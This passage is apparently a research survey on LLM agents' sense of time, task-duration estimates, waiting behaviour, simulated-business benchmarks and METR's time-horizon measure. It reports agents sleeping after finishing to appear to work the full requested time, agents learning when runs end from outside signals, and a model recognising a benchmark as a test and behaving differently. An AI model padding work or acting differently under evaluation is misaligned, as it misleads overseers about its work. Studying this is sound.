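Wang and colleagues first tested their hypothesis on 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths. They told six open models that the same system had written both responses at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when they also saw the token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps showing that the longer response had taken less time, contrary to what the token counts suggested, and counted answers that matched the timestamps as correct. The two smallest models were right only 13% and 16% of the time, while two models trained to reason at length were right 94% and 99% of the time.

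The models associate longer texts with longer writing times, and the better ones give more weight to a clock than to a word count. However, they could have learned both from their training text, and the test didn't cover time they had spent themselves.

In a second experiment, the models answered 2,017 questions with and without a message that the user was in a hurry. With the message, answers were about 11% shorter on easy questions and 5.5% shorter on difficult science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. The models may have learned only that people in a hurry want short answers.

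The third experiment was a game in which an agent searches a grid for a hidden bomb before it explodes. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds, and the agent saw the remaining time at each step. Two of the four models wrote less and less as time ran out. The number of tokens written gave the exact elapsed time in this game, because only writing took time.

### Estimating the length of a task

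Garikaparthi asked models how long they would take to do 68 short tasks, then timed them. The tasks took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high, though both gave somewhat longer estimates for tasks that took longer. Two small open models came closer on average, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

He also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 pairs chosen so that simple rules of thumb would fail. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 got only 2 of these right, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. This evidence is weak because the other three models did about as well as guessing. If all four had guessed independently, there would be about a 12% chance of at least one doing this badly.

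Having just done a task didn't help the models much in estimating how long it had taken. GPT-4o typically reported 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds. When it worked as an agent on six longer tasks, it reported that ten-minute runs had taken 30 seconds. The models tested are well over a year old, and they had no clock in the single-turn tests.

### Knowing the time and using it

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents that know the time act on it when information goes stale. In their dataset, TicToc, an agent looks something up with a tool, some time passes, and the user asks a question that depends on the earlier result. The agent can answer from that result or call the tool again. It should call again for a stock price that is a few minutes old, but not for the radius of the Earth.

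The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, used them to produce 1,864 conversations, and made three versions of each conversation with different time gaps before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases where people had a clear preference and compared 18 models' choices with those preferences. A model's score is the average of the share of needed calls it made and the share of unneeded calls it avoided, so guessing earns 50%.

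The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model reached 65% even with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models made more of the needed calls but also more of the unneeded ones. Stating the length of the gap outright hardly helped.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models judged the age of information by the number of turns. An agent that does this would treat a result as fresh after a six-hour sleep, which adds only one turn, and as stale after a few minutes of rapid polling.

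Timestamps appeared in one model family's written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases, which may help explain what went wrong. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped two of the stronger models, and training on part of the dataset greatly improved several small ones.

Training also worked in a more artificial setting. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into a small model's internal computations instead of writing it in the prompt. The model had to decide, for example, whether a background job had finished or a stored result had expired. It chose correctly 93% of the time, but only 33% when the researchers gave it the wrong number of seconds, so it was using the number. A version trained with written timestamps did better, at 99%. In both versions an outside clock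 kept the time, and the model learned only how to use it.

### Deadlines in turns and in seconds

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of units. Two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated the terms of a job offer, such as salary and vacation, and had to agree within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule, so they could in principle have calculated the remaining time from the number of words exchanged.

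Agents with a time limit in minutes reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When every message included the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 32%. When the limit was five to nine messages instead, they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time.

The agents were therefore capable of finding a deal, and they weren't short of turns. They exchanged about seven messages on average in the timed negotiations, but when the limit was five messages, 99% of negotiations ended in a deal. Not knowing the time explains only part of the difference, because most negotiations with a countdown still failed. Sehgal and colleagues also found that describing the urgency in words sometimes worked better than a countdown, and that telling the agents to track time helped some models and hurt others. An agent's horizon in seconds may depend on how the harness presents the deadline, even if its horizon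 in turns is reliable.

### Working for a requested time

Those negotiations lasted minutes, and the agents had no clock to check. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested recent agents over much longer periods and let them look up the time. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to reproducing research papers, and removed the benchmarks' own time limits. They then told the agents to "work on this task for a full" number of minutes or hours.

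Each agent did each task three times, in separate runs with different requested durations. The longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Across all tasks, requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours, but only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded how long the agent worked. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the company's Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its Codex harness.

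| Result | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Runs that ended too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Runs that ended too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor between runtime and request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Within-task slope | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, usually after about a third of the requested time. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests. On a 75-second request, the 5% margin allows an error of less than four seconds, and a single step may take longer than that.

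The within-task slope measures how much an agent's runtime changes when it is asked to spend longer on the same task. If the requested time is k times longer, the agent works about k^slope times longer, so a slope of 1 means that runtime grows in proportion to the request and a slope of 0 means that the request has no effect. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked 1.9 times longer, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times. The slope compares runs of the same task because the longest requests went to the hardest tasks, which take longer anyway. Without this correction, Fable's slope would be 0.59.

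Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. Its slope was 0.77 on open-ended work, such as improving a program that can always get better, and 0.16 on the other tasks. In one programming contest, when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61.

The harness could also have caused the difference between the agents, so the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's slope by about 0.15, while the gap between the models stayed near 0.7. The share of runs that ended on time changed more. Astra's fell from 61% to 27% in Claude Code, though those runs went through a different online service, which may have caused some of the drop.

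Some of Fable's overruns happened because it started counting late. It often did most of its thinking before it first checked a clock, then counted the requested time from that moment. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

### Filling the time and using it

An agent can end on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used transcripts to classify 158 of Astra's runs. In 14 (9%), the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

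The share was higher among on-time runs on tasks other than quiz questions. Astra slept in 14 of 49 such runs and Sol in 3 of 13. Fable had only four such runs and was still working near the end of each. These numbers are small, and most of the runs came from three benchmarks. Fable also padded its time in at least one case. It had the answer to a science question after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until its 75 seconds were up.

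These sleeps differ from the six-hour sleep in the earlier examples, although the two look the same when measured in tokens, calls or hours. An agent that sleeps while a job runs needs the time to pass because the result doesn't exist yet, whereas one that sleeps after finishing only needs the timer to reach the requested number. The researchers therefore counted an agent as working if a job it needed was running near the end of the agent's run.

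Suppose an agent is asked to work for an hour, finishes after ten minutes and sleeps for the other 50. It has kept to the requested time, but it made the same choices about the task as it would have if given ten minutes. An evaluator who saw only the runtime would credit it with an hour of work and might conclude that it can plan an hour ahead.

Sleeping isn't necessarily the agent's mistake, because the instruction required a full period of work even on questions that take a minute to answer, and stopping early would have disobeyed it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't treat sleeping as evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring, but they think evaluations should check whether agents are open about how they spent their time.

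More time seldom improved the results. For all three agents, nearly two-thirds of tasks had the same score at the longest request as at the shortest, and only about a quarter had a better one. In some cases the agents may have wasted the time, and in others their answer was already correct. More time did help on some tasks, such as a computer-use task where Fable scored 36% with 15 minutes and 100% with an hour.

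### Looking ahead and looking back

To plan without a requested duration, an agent has to predict how long a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents for such forecasts and compared them with the time taken in separate runs that had no requested duration. Most forecasts were too high, including 83% of Sol's. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable.

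Fable was therefore the best of the three at predicting its runtime and by far the worst at controlling it, while Astra was much better at control than at prediction. Prediction errors can affect planning even if the agent watches the clock closely. Sol overestimated its runtime by about three times on average, so it might forecast nine hours for a three-hour task and wrongly conclude that it couldn't meet an eight-hour deadline. An agent that sleeps until a job is done also needs the separate skill of predicting how long the job will take.

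The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual runtimes. Earlier models had done worse in a preliminary study on rebuilding programs, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tended to predict about an hour and a half regardless of the program. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated only because its runs lasted 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its predictions were far too long on average.

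Estimating runtime after a task was much easier as long as the agents could see time cues. For 23 finished tasks, Sol's typical estimate of its own runtime was off by 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, which was reasonable given the missing evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also removed the models' hidden reasoning, and most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. On the other tasks, the three agents' typical errors were factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

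The agents had many clues to elapsed time, such as the dates on files and the running times that test programs print. In a preliminary study, the number of visible events in a Claude Code transcript correlated slightly better with runtime (0.91) than the agents' own estimates did (0.86). In Codex, both correlations were lower, at 0.52 for event counts and 0.48 for the agents' estimates.

### Budgets of tool calls and tokens

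An agent can count its tool calls by reading its own history, so a budget of calls should be easier to keep to than a budget of minutes. Agents still do better when something else counts the calls for them. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a fixed number of web searches and page visits to answer difficult questions. With a budget of 100 of each, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches and 1.4 page visits before it stopped, and it answered 12.6% of the questions correctly.

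The researchers then added a tracker that showed, after every tool result, how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. Accuracy rose to 14.6% with the same budget. With a budget of ten of each, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it scored with 100, and cost 31% less per question. A fuller system called BATS, which also used the remaining budget to decide when to check an answer or try a different approach, reached 24.6%.

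Besides counting, the tracker included advice on how to use tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of the remaining budget. Some of the improvement may have come from this guidance.

Tokens are harder to budget, because an agent has to predict how much it will write. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on three kinds of tasks with token or turn limits. They also recorded runs in a simulated warehouse with budgets for money, weeks and storage. They then showed each model the first part of its own run and asked how much more it would use. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible within the budget.

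In the warehouse, even the best model's ranges contained the true amount only about half the time, and most results were worse. Models underestimated the remaining amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at these estimates (about 0.35).

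The estimates were still useful because stopping a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by at most 4.2 percentage points. Training taught a small model to recognize impossible tasks about 90% of the time, but its estimated ranges still missed the true amount more than half the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so they had learned little about budgets in general.

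Lin and colleagues found that models underestimate how many tokens they will use, whereas AgentTime found that they overestimate how many minutes they will take. The same agent can make both errors if it also overestimates how long each token takes. For example, it might expect to write 5,000 tokens at 0.06 seconds each, for a total of 300 seconds, but actually write 10,000 at 0.01 seconds each, for a total of 100 seconds. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation, but it shows why skill at planning in one unit may not carry over to another.

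### Keeping time and caring about later outcomes

All these experiments measure how well an agent can plan in a particular unit, not whether it cares about consequences many of those units away. Astra can work for almost exactly as long as a user asks, but we can't infer from this how it would weigh a reward that arrives a month after its run ends.

A choice between less now and more later, as in Carlsmith's coin example, could measure an agent's planning horizon if the agent understood the delay. The negotiation experiments came closest to offering this choice, because an agent could accept an offer or hold out for better terms. But an agent that held out until time ran out might have cared more about the terms than the risk, or might not have known that time was short.

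Poor timekeeping is also weak protection against long-term plans. An agent doesn't need a sense of time to sleep until a set date, and most agents can check a clock with a single command. Bad estimates could also weaken a safety measure. For example, a model successfully trained to ignore anything more than an hour away would act on outcomes up to three hours away if it underestimated delays by a factor of three.

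Better timekeeping would help such a model stay within its limit, but it would also help a model with long-term goals choose when to act. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call control over time "dual-use" for this reason. They cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents were apparently from OpenAI's internal runs.

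## Tests in which agents must wait for results

AgentTime told its agents how long to work, but an agent waiting for a job usually doesn't know how long the wait will last, so it has to decide when to check on the job and what to do in the meantime. Several benchmarks test these decisions. They differ in what makes time pass: a clock, the agent's own progress, the tokens it writes or a command that skips ahead to the next day.

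### Sleeping or checking

She and colleagues simulate a cluster, a group of computers that run programs under shared control. The agent has just started a job and can either sleep for a chosen number of seconds or check whether the job has finished. An image update takes 35 seconds on average, a service restart 45 and a cluster scale-up 55. Durations vary by roughly 22% around these averages, so even an agent that knew them would need to sleep a little longer than average for the job to be likely to have finished.

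The agent's score, where lower is better, is

N × exp(d/T)

N is the number of checks, T is the job's true duration, and d is the delay between the job's end and the check that confirms it. If a job takes 50 seconds, an agent that sleeps for 60 seconds and checks once scores exp(10/50) = 1.22. An agent that checks at 40 seconds and again at 50 gets the result as soon as the job ends but scores 2.

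A single check also scores 2 if exp(d/T) = 2, which happens when the delay d is T × ln 2, or about 69% of the job's length. A second check therefore worsens the score as much as a delay of 35 seconds on a 50-second job, or 4 hours 10 minutes on a six-hour job.

Later checks count for less. The third counts as much as a delay of 41% of the job's length, and the tenth as much as a delay of about 11%. Polling a six-hour job 720 times gives a score of 720, the same as checking once but 39.5 hours late. The formula that discounts by both calls and hours instead treats every call as equal to the same number of minutes of delay, however long the job is. That seems more realistic for long jobs, since a check uses about the same number of tokens whether the job takes a minute or a day.

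She and colleagues tested four models over 12 episodes. Before each episode, the model saw how long it had slept in earlier ones and how many checks it had needed. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1 had low scores from the start and changed little. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which was long enough for a typical job of any of the three kinds. On jobs of exactly average length, a 60-second wait would score 1.10 for the scale-up, 1.40 for the restart and 2.04 for the image update. Qwen3-next's scores were competitive, but it would have had to change its wait if the jobs had taken ten minutes.

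The prompt told the models to start with a cautious wait and then shorten it by 10–20% at a time. The drop in wait times therefore shows that the models could follow this advice, but it is weaker evidence that they would have worked out the strategy themselves.

In a longer run, another model, Kimi K2, had no history at first, so it reasoned from the commands and slept 60 seconds for the scale-up, 90 for the restart and 120 for the image update. The scale-up actually took the longest and the image update the shortest. Kimi K2 then shortened its waits for the restart from 90 seconds to 45. In episode 24 it mistook this trend, which came from its own choices, for a sign that the system had become faster. It decided to sleep for 40 seconds, less than the restart's average length. The history made this mistake easy because it didn't include when each job finished, and a successful check shows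 only that the job took no longer than the wait.

### Working while results are on the way

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025) gave agents other work to do while they waited, which the previous test did not. The agents prepare food in a simulated kitchen, where a good plan uses waiting time for other steps, such as cutting lettuce while a burger cooks. An agent using GPT-4o completed 47% of the synchronous tasks, which have no such delays, but only 11% of the asynchronous ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

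*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, though none of the strongest of late 2026. A main agent divides a task among subagents, which are copies of the same model, and keeps working while they run. By the time a subagent reports back, the main agent may have written files or made decisions that the report contradicts. The benchmark has 200 tasks, 25 for each of eight scenarios.

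| Scenario | Example | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Late authoritative result | An invoice's details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | 29.1 |
| Stale result | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | New evidence about a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the causes | 31.2 |
| Duplicate result | A message that a piece of work is complete arrives a second time | 8.6 |
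| Partial result | Some columns of a spreadsheet arrive before the complete version | 21.3 |
| Failed subagent | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order | 12.2 |
| Wider scope | An audio file for a whole slideshow arrives after the agent has planned to put it on one slide | 57.5 |
| Slow subagent | An important diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run at once | 60.7 |

Half of the score is for the outcome, and half is for how the agent responded: whether it made the necessary changes, kept work that was still valid, avoided forbidden changes and checked the result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three criteria that applied to its response and reached the right outcome, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2 = 83.3.

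The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 45.1 and the worst 19.2. Programs written specifically for each event scored 96 to 99, which shows that the tasks were solvable. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their whole plan after every result raised their scores by only about three points.

Some of the zeros come from agents that didn't wait, since an agent that ends its run before a result arrives scores 0 for that result. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent was still working on one of two sets of plans. This shut the subagent down, so those plans never arrived.

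Zeng and colleagues also ran every task in a batched mode, in which the main agent gets all the results together once every subagent has finished. The average success rate was slightly higher in this mode (29.7%) than when results arrived one by one and the agent was free to work while it waited (26.0%). All nine agents did worse without batching, and eight of them also used more tokens.

This benchmark measures lateness by the agent's progress instead of by the clock, which makes the tests repeatable. The software holds each result until the task reaches a certain state, such as when a particular file exists, and usually gives the main agent up to four responses between deliveries. A result that took five seconds and one that took five hours would therefore arrive at the same point in the agent's work. An agent that slept while waiting for a held result might receive it only when a time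 limit released it, because sleeping makes no progress on the task.

### Thinking while the world moves

An agent can also let time pass by thinking, though in most tests the environment stands still until the agent acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes this pause from three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake and cooking with a partner. The game advances one step each time the model writes a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't produced an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction. At 8,000 tokens per step, a model that thinks for 24,000 tokens has in effect waited for three steps.

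A study of AgileThinker compared it on games with an agent that plans at length and one that has to answer within each step. As the time per step, measured in tokens, fell from 32,000 to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 because it carried out plans for situations that no longer existed. The quick agent could keep up, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. AgileThinker ran two models at once, one that planned without interruption and another that read the unfinished plan and chose each move. AgileThinker scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games.

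The experiment used DeepSeek V3 and R1, which are old models. It also checked whether tokens are a fair substitute for time. On DeepSeek's own service, running time was almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens written, at about 0.047 seconds per token. Wen and colleagues then ran the games in real time, advancing them every six minutes, roughly the time the models needed to write 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker again did best in all three games.

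Schneider and colleagues, whose turn-based agent lost almost all its reward in games that didn't pause between its moves, also trained agents in games of this kind. They gave these agents 1,600 tokens of time per step at first, then gradually less, and added each new game state to the model's context while it was still reasoning. When the time per step then fell from 400 tokens to 50, these agents lost 18% of their reward on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones.

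The agents' failures show what they had learned about waiting. On an unfamiliar road-crossing task at 50 tokens per step, the turn-based agent lost every game because a car hit it while it was thinking. Another agent, trained to stop reasoning at a fixed limit, always moved in time but made a fatal mistake in 76% of games. The agent with the gradual training won 69% of its games. It had learned when thinking longer was worth the time, which an agent cannot do if it always finishes its reasoning or always stops at a fixed limit.

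*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncLLM, which needs no extra training. The system runs several streams of text from the same model in parallel, and each stream can read the others' work as it appears. One stream can check for new input while another reasons about what has already arrived.

One test of the AsyncLLM agent used 34 tasks in which an agent reads a running program's logs and looks for problems such as a memory leak. An ordinary agent that read the whole log before answering was right on 21 tasks. The AsyncLLM agent was right on 19, but on average it answered after 55% of the log and used less than half as many rounds of computation (3,837 instead of 8,452). Without an instruction to ignore unrelated issues, the model's reasoning about them took so long that the model fell behind the log and got fewer than 10% of the tasks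 right.

Parallel streams also make token counts a poorer measure of time. The AsyncLLM agent had about two active streams on average. If both wrote a token in every round, it produced about 7,900 tokens, nearly as many as the ordinary agent, in less than half the rounds. Under a token limit, the two agents would appear almost equal, although the AsyncLLM agent could respond to the world much sooner.

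### Businesses that run on simulated time

Few researchers can wait a year for a result, so tests of long waits often use simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent orders goods by email, and they arrive a few days later. Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning.

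A run ends after 2,000 messages, so the number of days it covers depends on the agent. If every message were a five-minute call, the run would last a week. An agent that only skipped to the next morning would run out of money after 250 days, and the test would stop it about ten days later, after about 260 calls. The longest run in the experiments, by o3-mini, lasted 222 days and included stretches in which the agent only waited for the next day.

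Waiting for deliveries caused some of the failures. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly believed its orders had already arrived and told its assistant to stock the machine with them. When this didn't work, it decided to close the business, and later tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

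These models are nearly two years old. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in late September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's balance.

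*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) has an agent run a small company for a simulated year. The agent accepts contracts, assigns employees to them and then issues a command that moves the clock to the next event. That event is usually the monthly payroll or a contract reaching 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% completion. Apart from payroll, a contract therefore takes about four of these commands whether it lasts a week or a month.

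The table compares the simulations by their different units. The number of turns for YC-Bench is an estimate based on how often Claude Opus 4.6 updated its notes.

| Test | Simulated time | Messages or turns | Tokens | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Up to 222 days | 2,000 at most | About 25 million | 5–10 hours |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | 3,000–6,000 | 60–100 million | — |
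| YC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 year | About 600 | 16.7 million | 70 minutes |

The token counts are only roughly comparable, because Andon Labs describes its figure as output tokens, while the other two include what the model reads. Even so, a simulated year takes five to ten times as many messages in Vending-Bench 2 as it takes turns in YC-Bench. One turn in YC-Bench covers about 14 simulated hours and takes about seven real seconds. The real time also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash finished the same simulated year in six minutes, using 3.8 million tokens, without going bankrupt, though it earned much less than Opus.

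None of these numbers is the agent's planning horizon. He et al. point out that in Vending-Bench a badly chosen price reduces sales the next day, so an agent can correct many mistakes without looking far ahead. They designed YC-Bench so that more consequences come late. Each completed contract builds trust with the client, which reduces the work on later contracts and gives access to better ones. About a third of the clients secretly increase the work after the agent accepts, and the agent can discover this only from contracts that fail.

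Of the 12 models tested, all from spring 2026 or earlier, only three started with $200,000 and ended with more than $1 million on average. Opus 4.6 came first with $1.27 million. The good and bad runs diverged after about 60 simulated days, when the better models were already concentrating on one or two clients.

The agents could see only their last 20 turns and any notes they had saved. At Opus's pace, 20 turns covered about 12 simulated days, but an agent that took twice as many turns per day would see only six. Since every contract had a deadline at least a week away, an agent that worked in small steps might no longer see its reasons for accepting a contract by the time it learned the result. Using notes was the best predictor of success, but notes didn't help an agent that ignored them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, accepted four contracts on the turn after it wrote down a rule to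 work on one at a time.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates a startup over an even longer period, 500 days. It reports that most leading models struggled to finish without going bankrupt, while the strongest wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash.

### Simulated waits and real ones

A simulated wait can test whether an agent remembers an order, expects it on the right day and keeps enough cash until then. It can also test whether the agent plans for a deadline. Vending-Bench 2 scores agents only on their bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent should stop buying stock that it can't sell in time. The original version also counted unsold goods, which gave agents less reason to plan for the end.

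As with timekeeping, success shows that an agent can pursue a distant goal it was given, but not that it would choose one. It also doesn't show whether the agent discounts by turns or by simulated days. In YC-Bench, a month-long contract takes about as many turns as a week-long one, but an agent that discounts by either unit might reject the longer contract simply because it means more payroll.

Simulated time also removes many of the problems of real waits. While the clock jumps from Monday to Friday, no login expires, no machine restarts and no person changes the instructions. The only surprises are those the designers wrote into the simulation. In Vending-Bench, a formula sets each day's sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the season, with some random variation, so an agent can learn the formula instead of how customers behave.

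A model may also know that the year is simulated. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 as a test and remembered details of the sales formula from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished 12th. Its caution may have had other causes, but when a model doubts that its suppliers are real, a low score is weak evidence of how far ahead it would plan in a real business.

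Evaluators could also overestimate a model's interest in distant rewards. If the model believes nothing is at stake, it might pursue a large final balance by taking risks it would avoid with real money.

Andon Labs has also tested models in real time with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which they start online businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, starting on November 30, 2026. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while Claude's businesses made 11 sales but lost about $203 each.

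We can't infer from these results how the same businesses would do over a year. A new website may need weeks to attract customers, so an agent can come first after 77 hours by spending almost nothing, even though that is a poor way to build a company. The real test has genuine customers and delays but a shorter horizon than the simulation, whose customers are invented.

Researchers could test how well simulated waits substitute for real ones by giving the same six-hour job to two groups of agents. One group would wait six real hours, and the other would use a simulated clock that jumps ahead. If both groups slept, checked for the result and used it in the same way, simulated time would be a reasonable substitute for waits of that length. If they differed, the researchers could add expired logins or changed instructions to the simulation to find out which part of the real wait mattered. The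 same comparison for a one-year wait would take a year, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

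## Measures of long-task ability and evaluations of long-horizon risk

An agent can get through a simulated year in minutes, so the length of a run is a poor guide to how hard the task was. The best-known measure of long-task ability is therefore based on how long a skilled person needs to do each task, not how long the agent takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the task-completion time horizon, for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

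### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. Another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 is an eight-hour task.

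Most of the task lengths come from timing skilled professionals, and the rest are estimates. If several people succeeded at a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times, and failed attempts are excluded. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, so a single slow person has less effect on the geometric mean.

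Each model attempts each task about eight times. The researchers then fit a curve for the probability of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is 0 and p is 0.5. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

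On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and should succeed on about 23% of eight-hour tasks.

By this measure, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period.

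A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

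### What the number does not measure

The time horizon isn't how long an agent can run without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. AgentTime measured a separate quantity, how long agents actually keep working.

Repeating a short task does not make it a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

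David Rein, a METR researcher, gave another interpretation in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He said the measure is meant to reflect something like the number of actions a task requires, with the necessary expertise factored out. He expects human time to correlate with the number of actions, but thinks the number of actions would be harder to estimate. Even within METR's tasks, the two correspond only loosely. One of the hardest tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, and Rein thinks it is difficult more because of the expertise required than because it takes many actions.

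### Scoring a task that is mostly waiting

Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to start the six-hour job from the earlier examples and use its result. The task takes 6 hours 20 minutes by the clock but only 20 minutes of work. With β at 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed 82% of the time if the task counts as 20 minutes long, but 27% if it counts as 6 hours 20 minutes.

Counting the wait could also inflate a model's horizon. A model that succeeds half the time on a set of 20-minute tasks has a horizon of 20 minutes. If evaluators add a six-hour wait to each task and the model can sleep through it without trouble, its horizon rises to 6 hours 20 minutes even though its success rate stays the same.

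In a list of clarifications for METR, one of the original paper's main authors defines the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" a model can replace with a 50% success rate. This definition supports the 20-minute rating. The thousand math problems are labor but not serial, because many people could do them at once. The six-hour wait is serial, because extra people can't shorten it, but it isn't labor.

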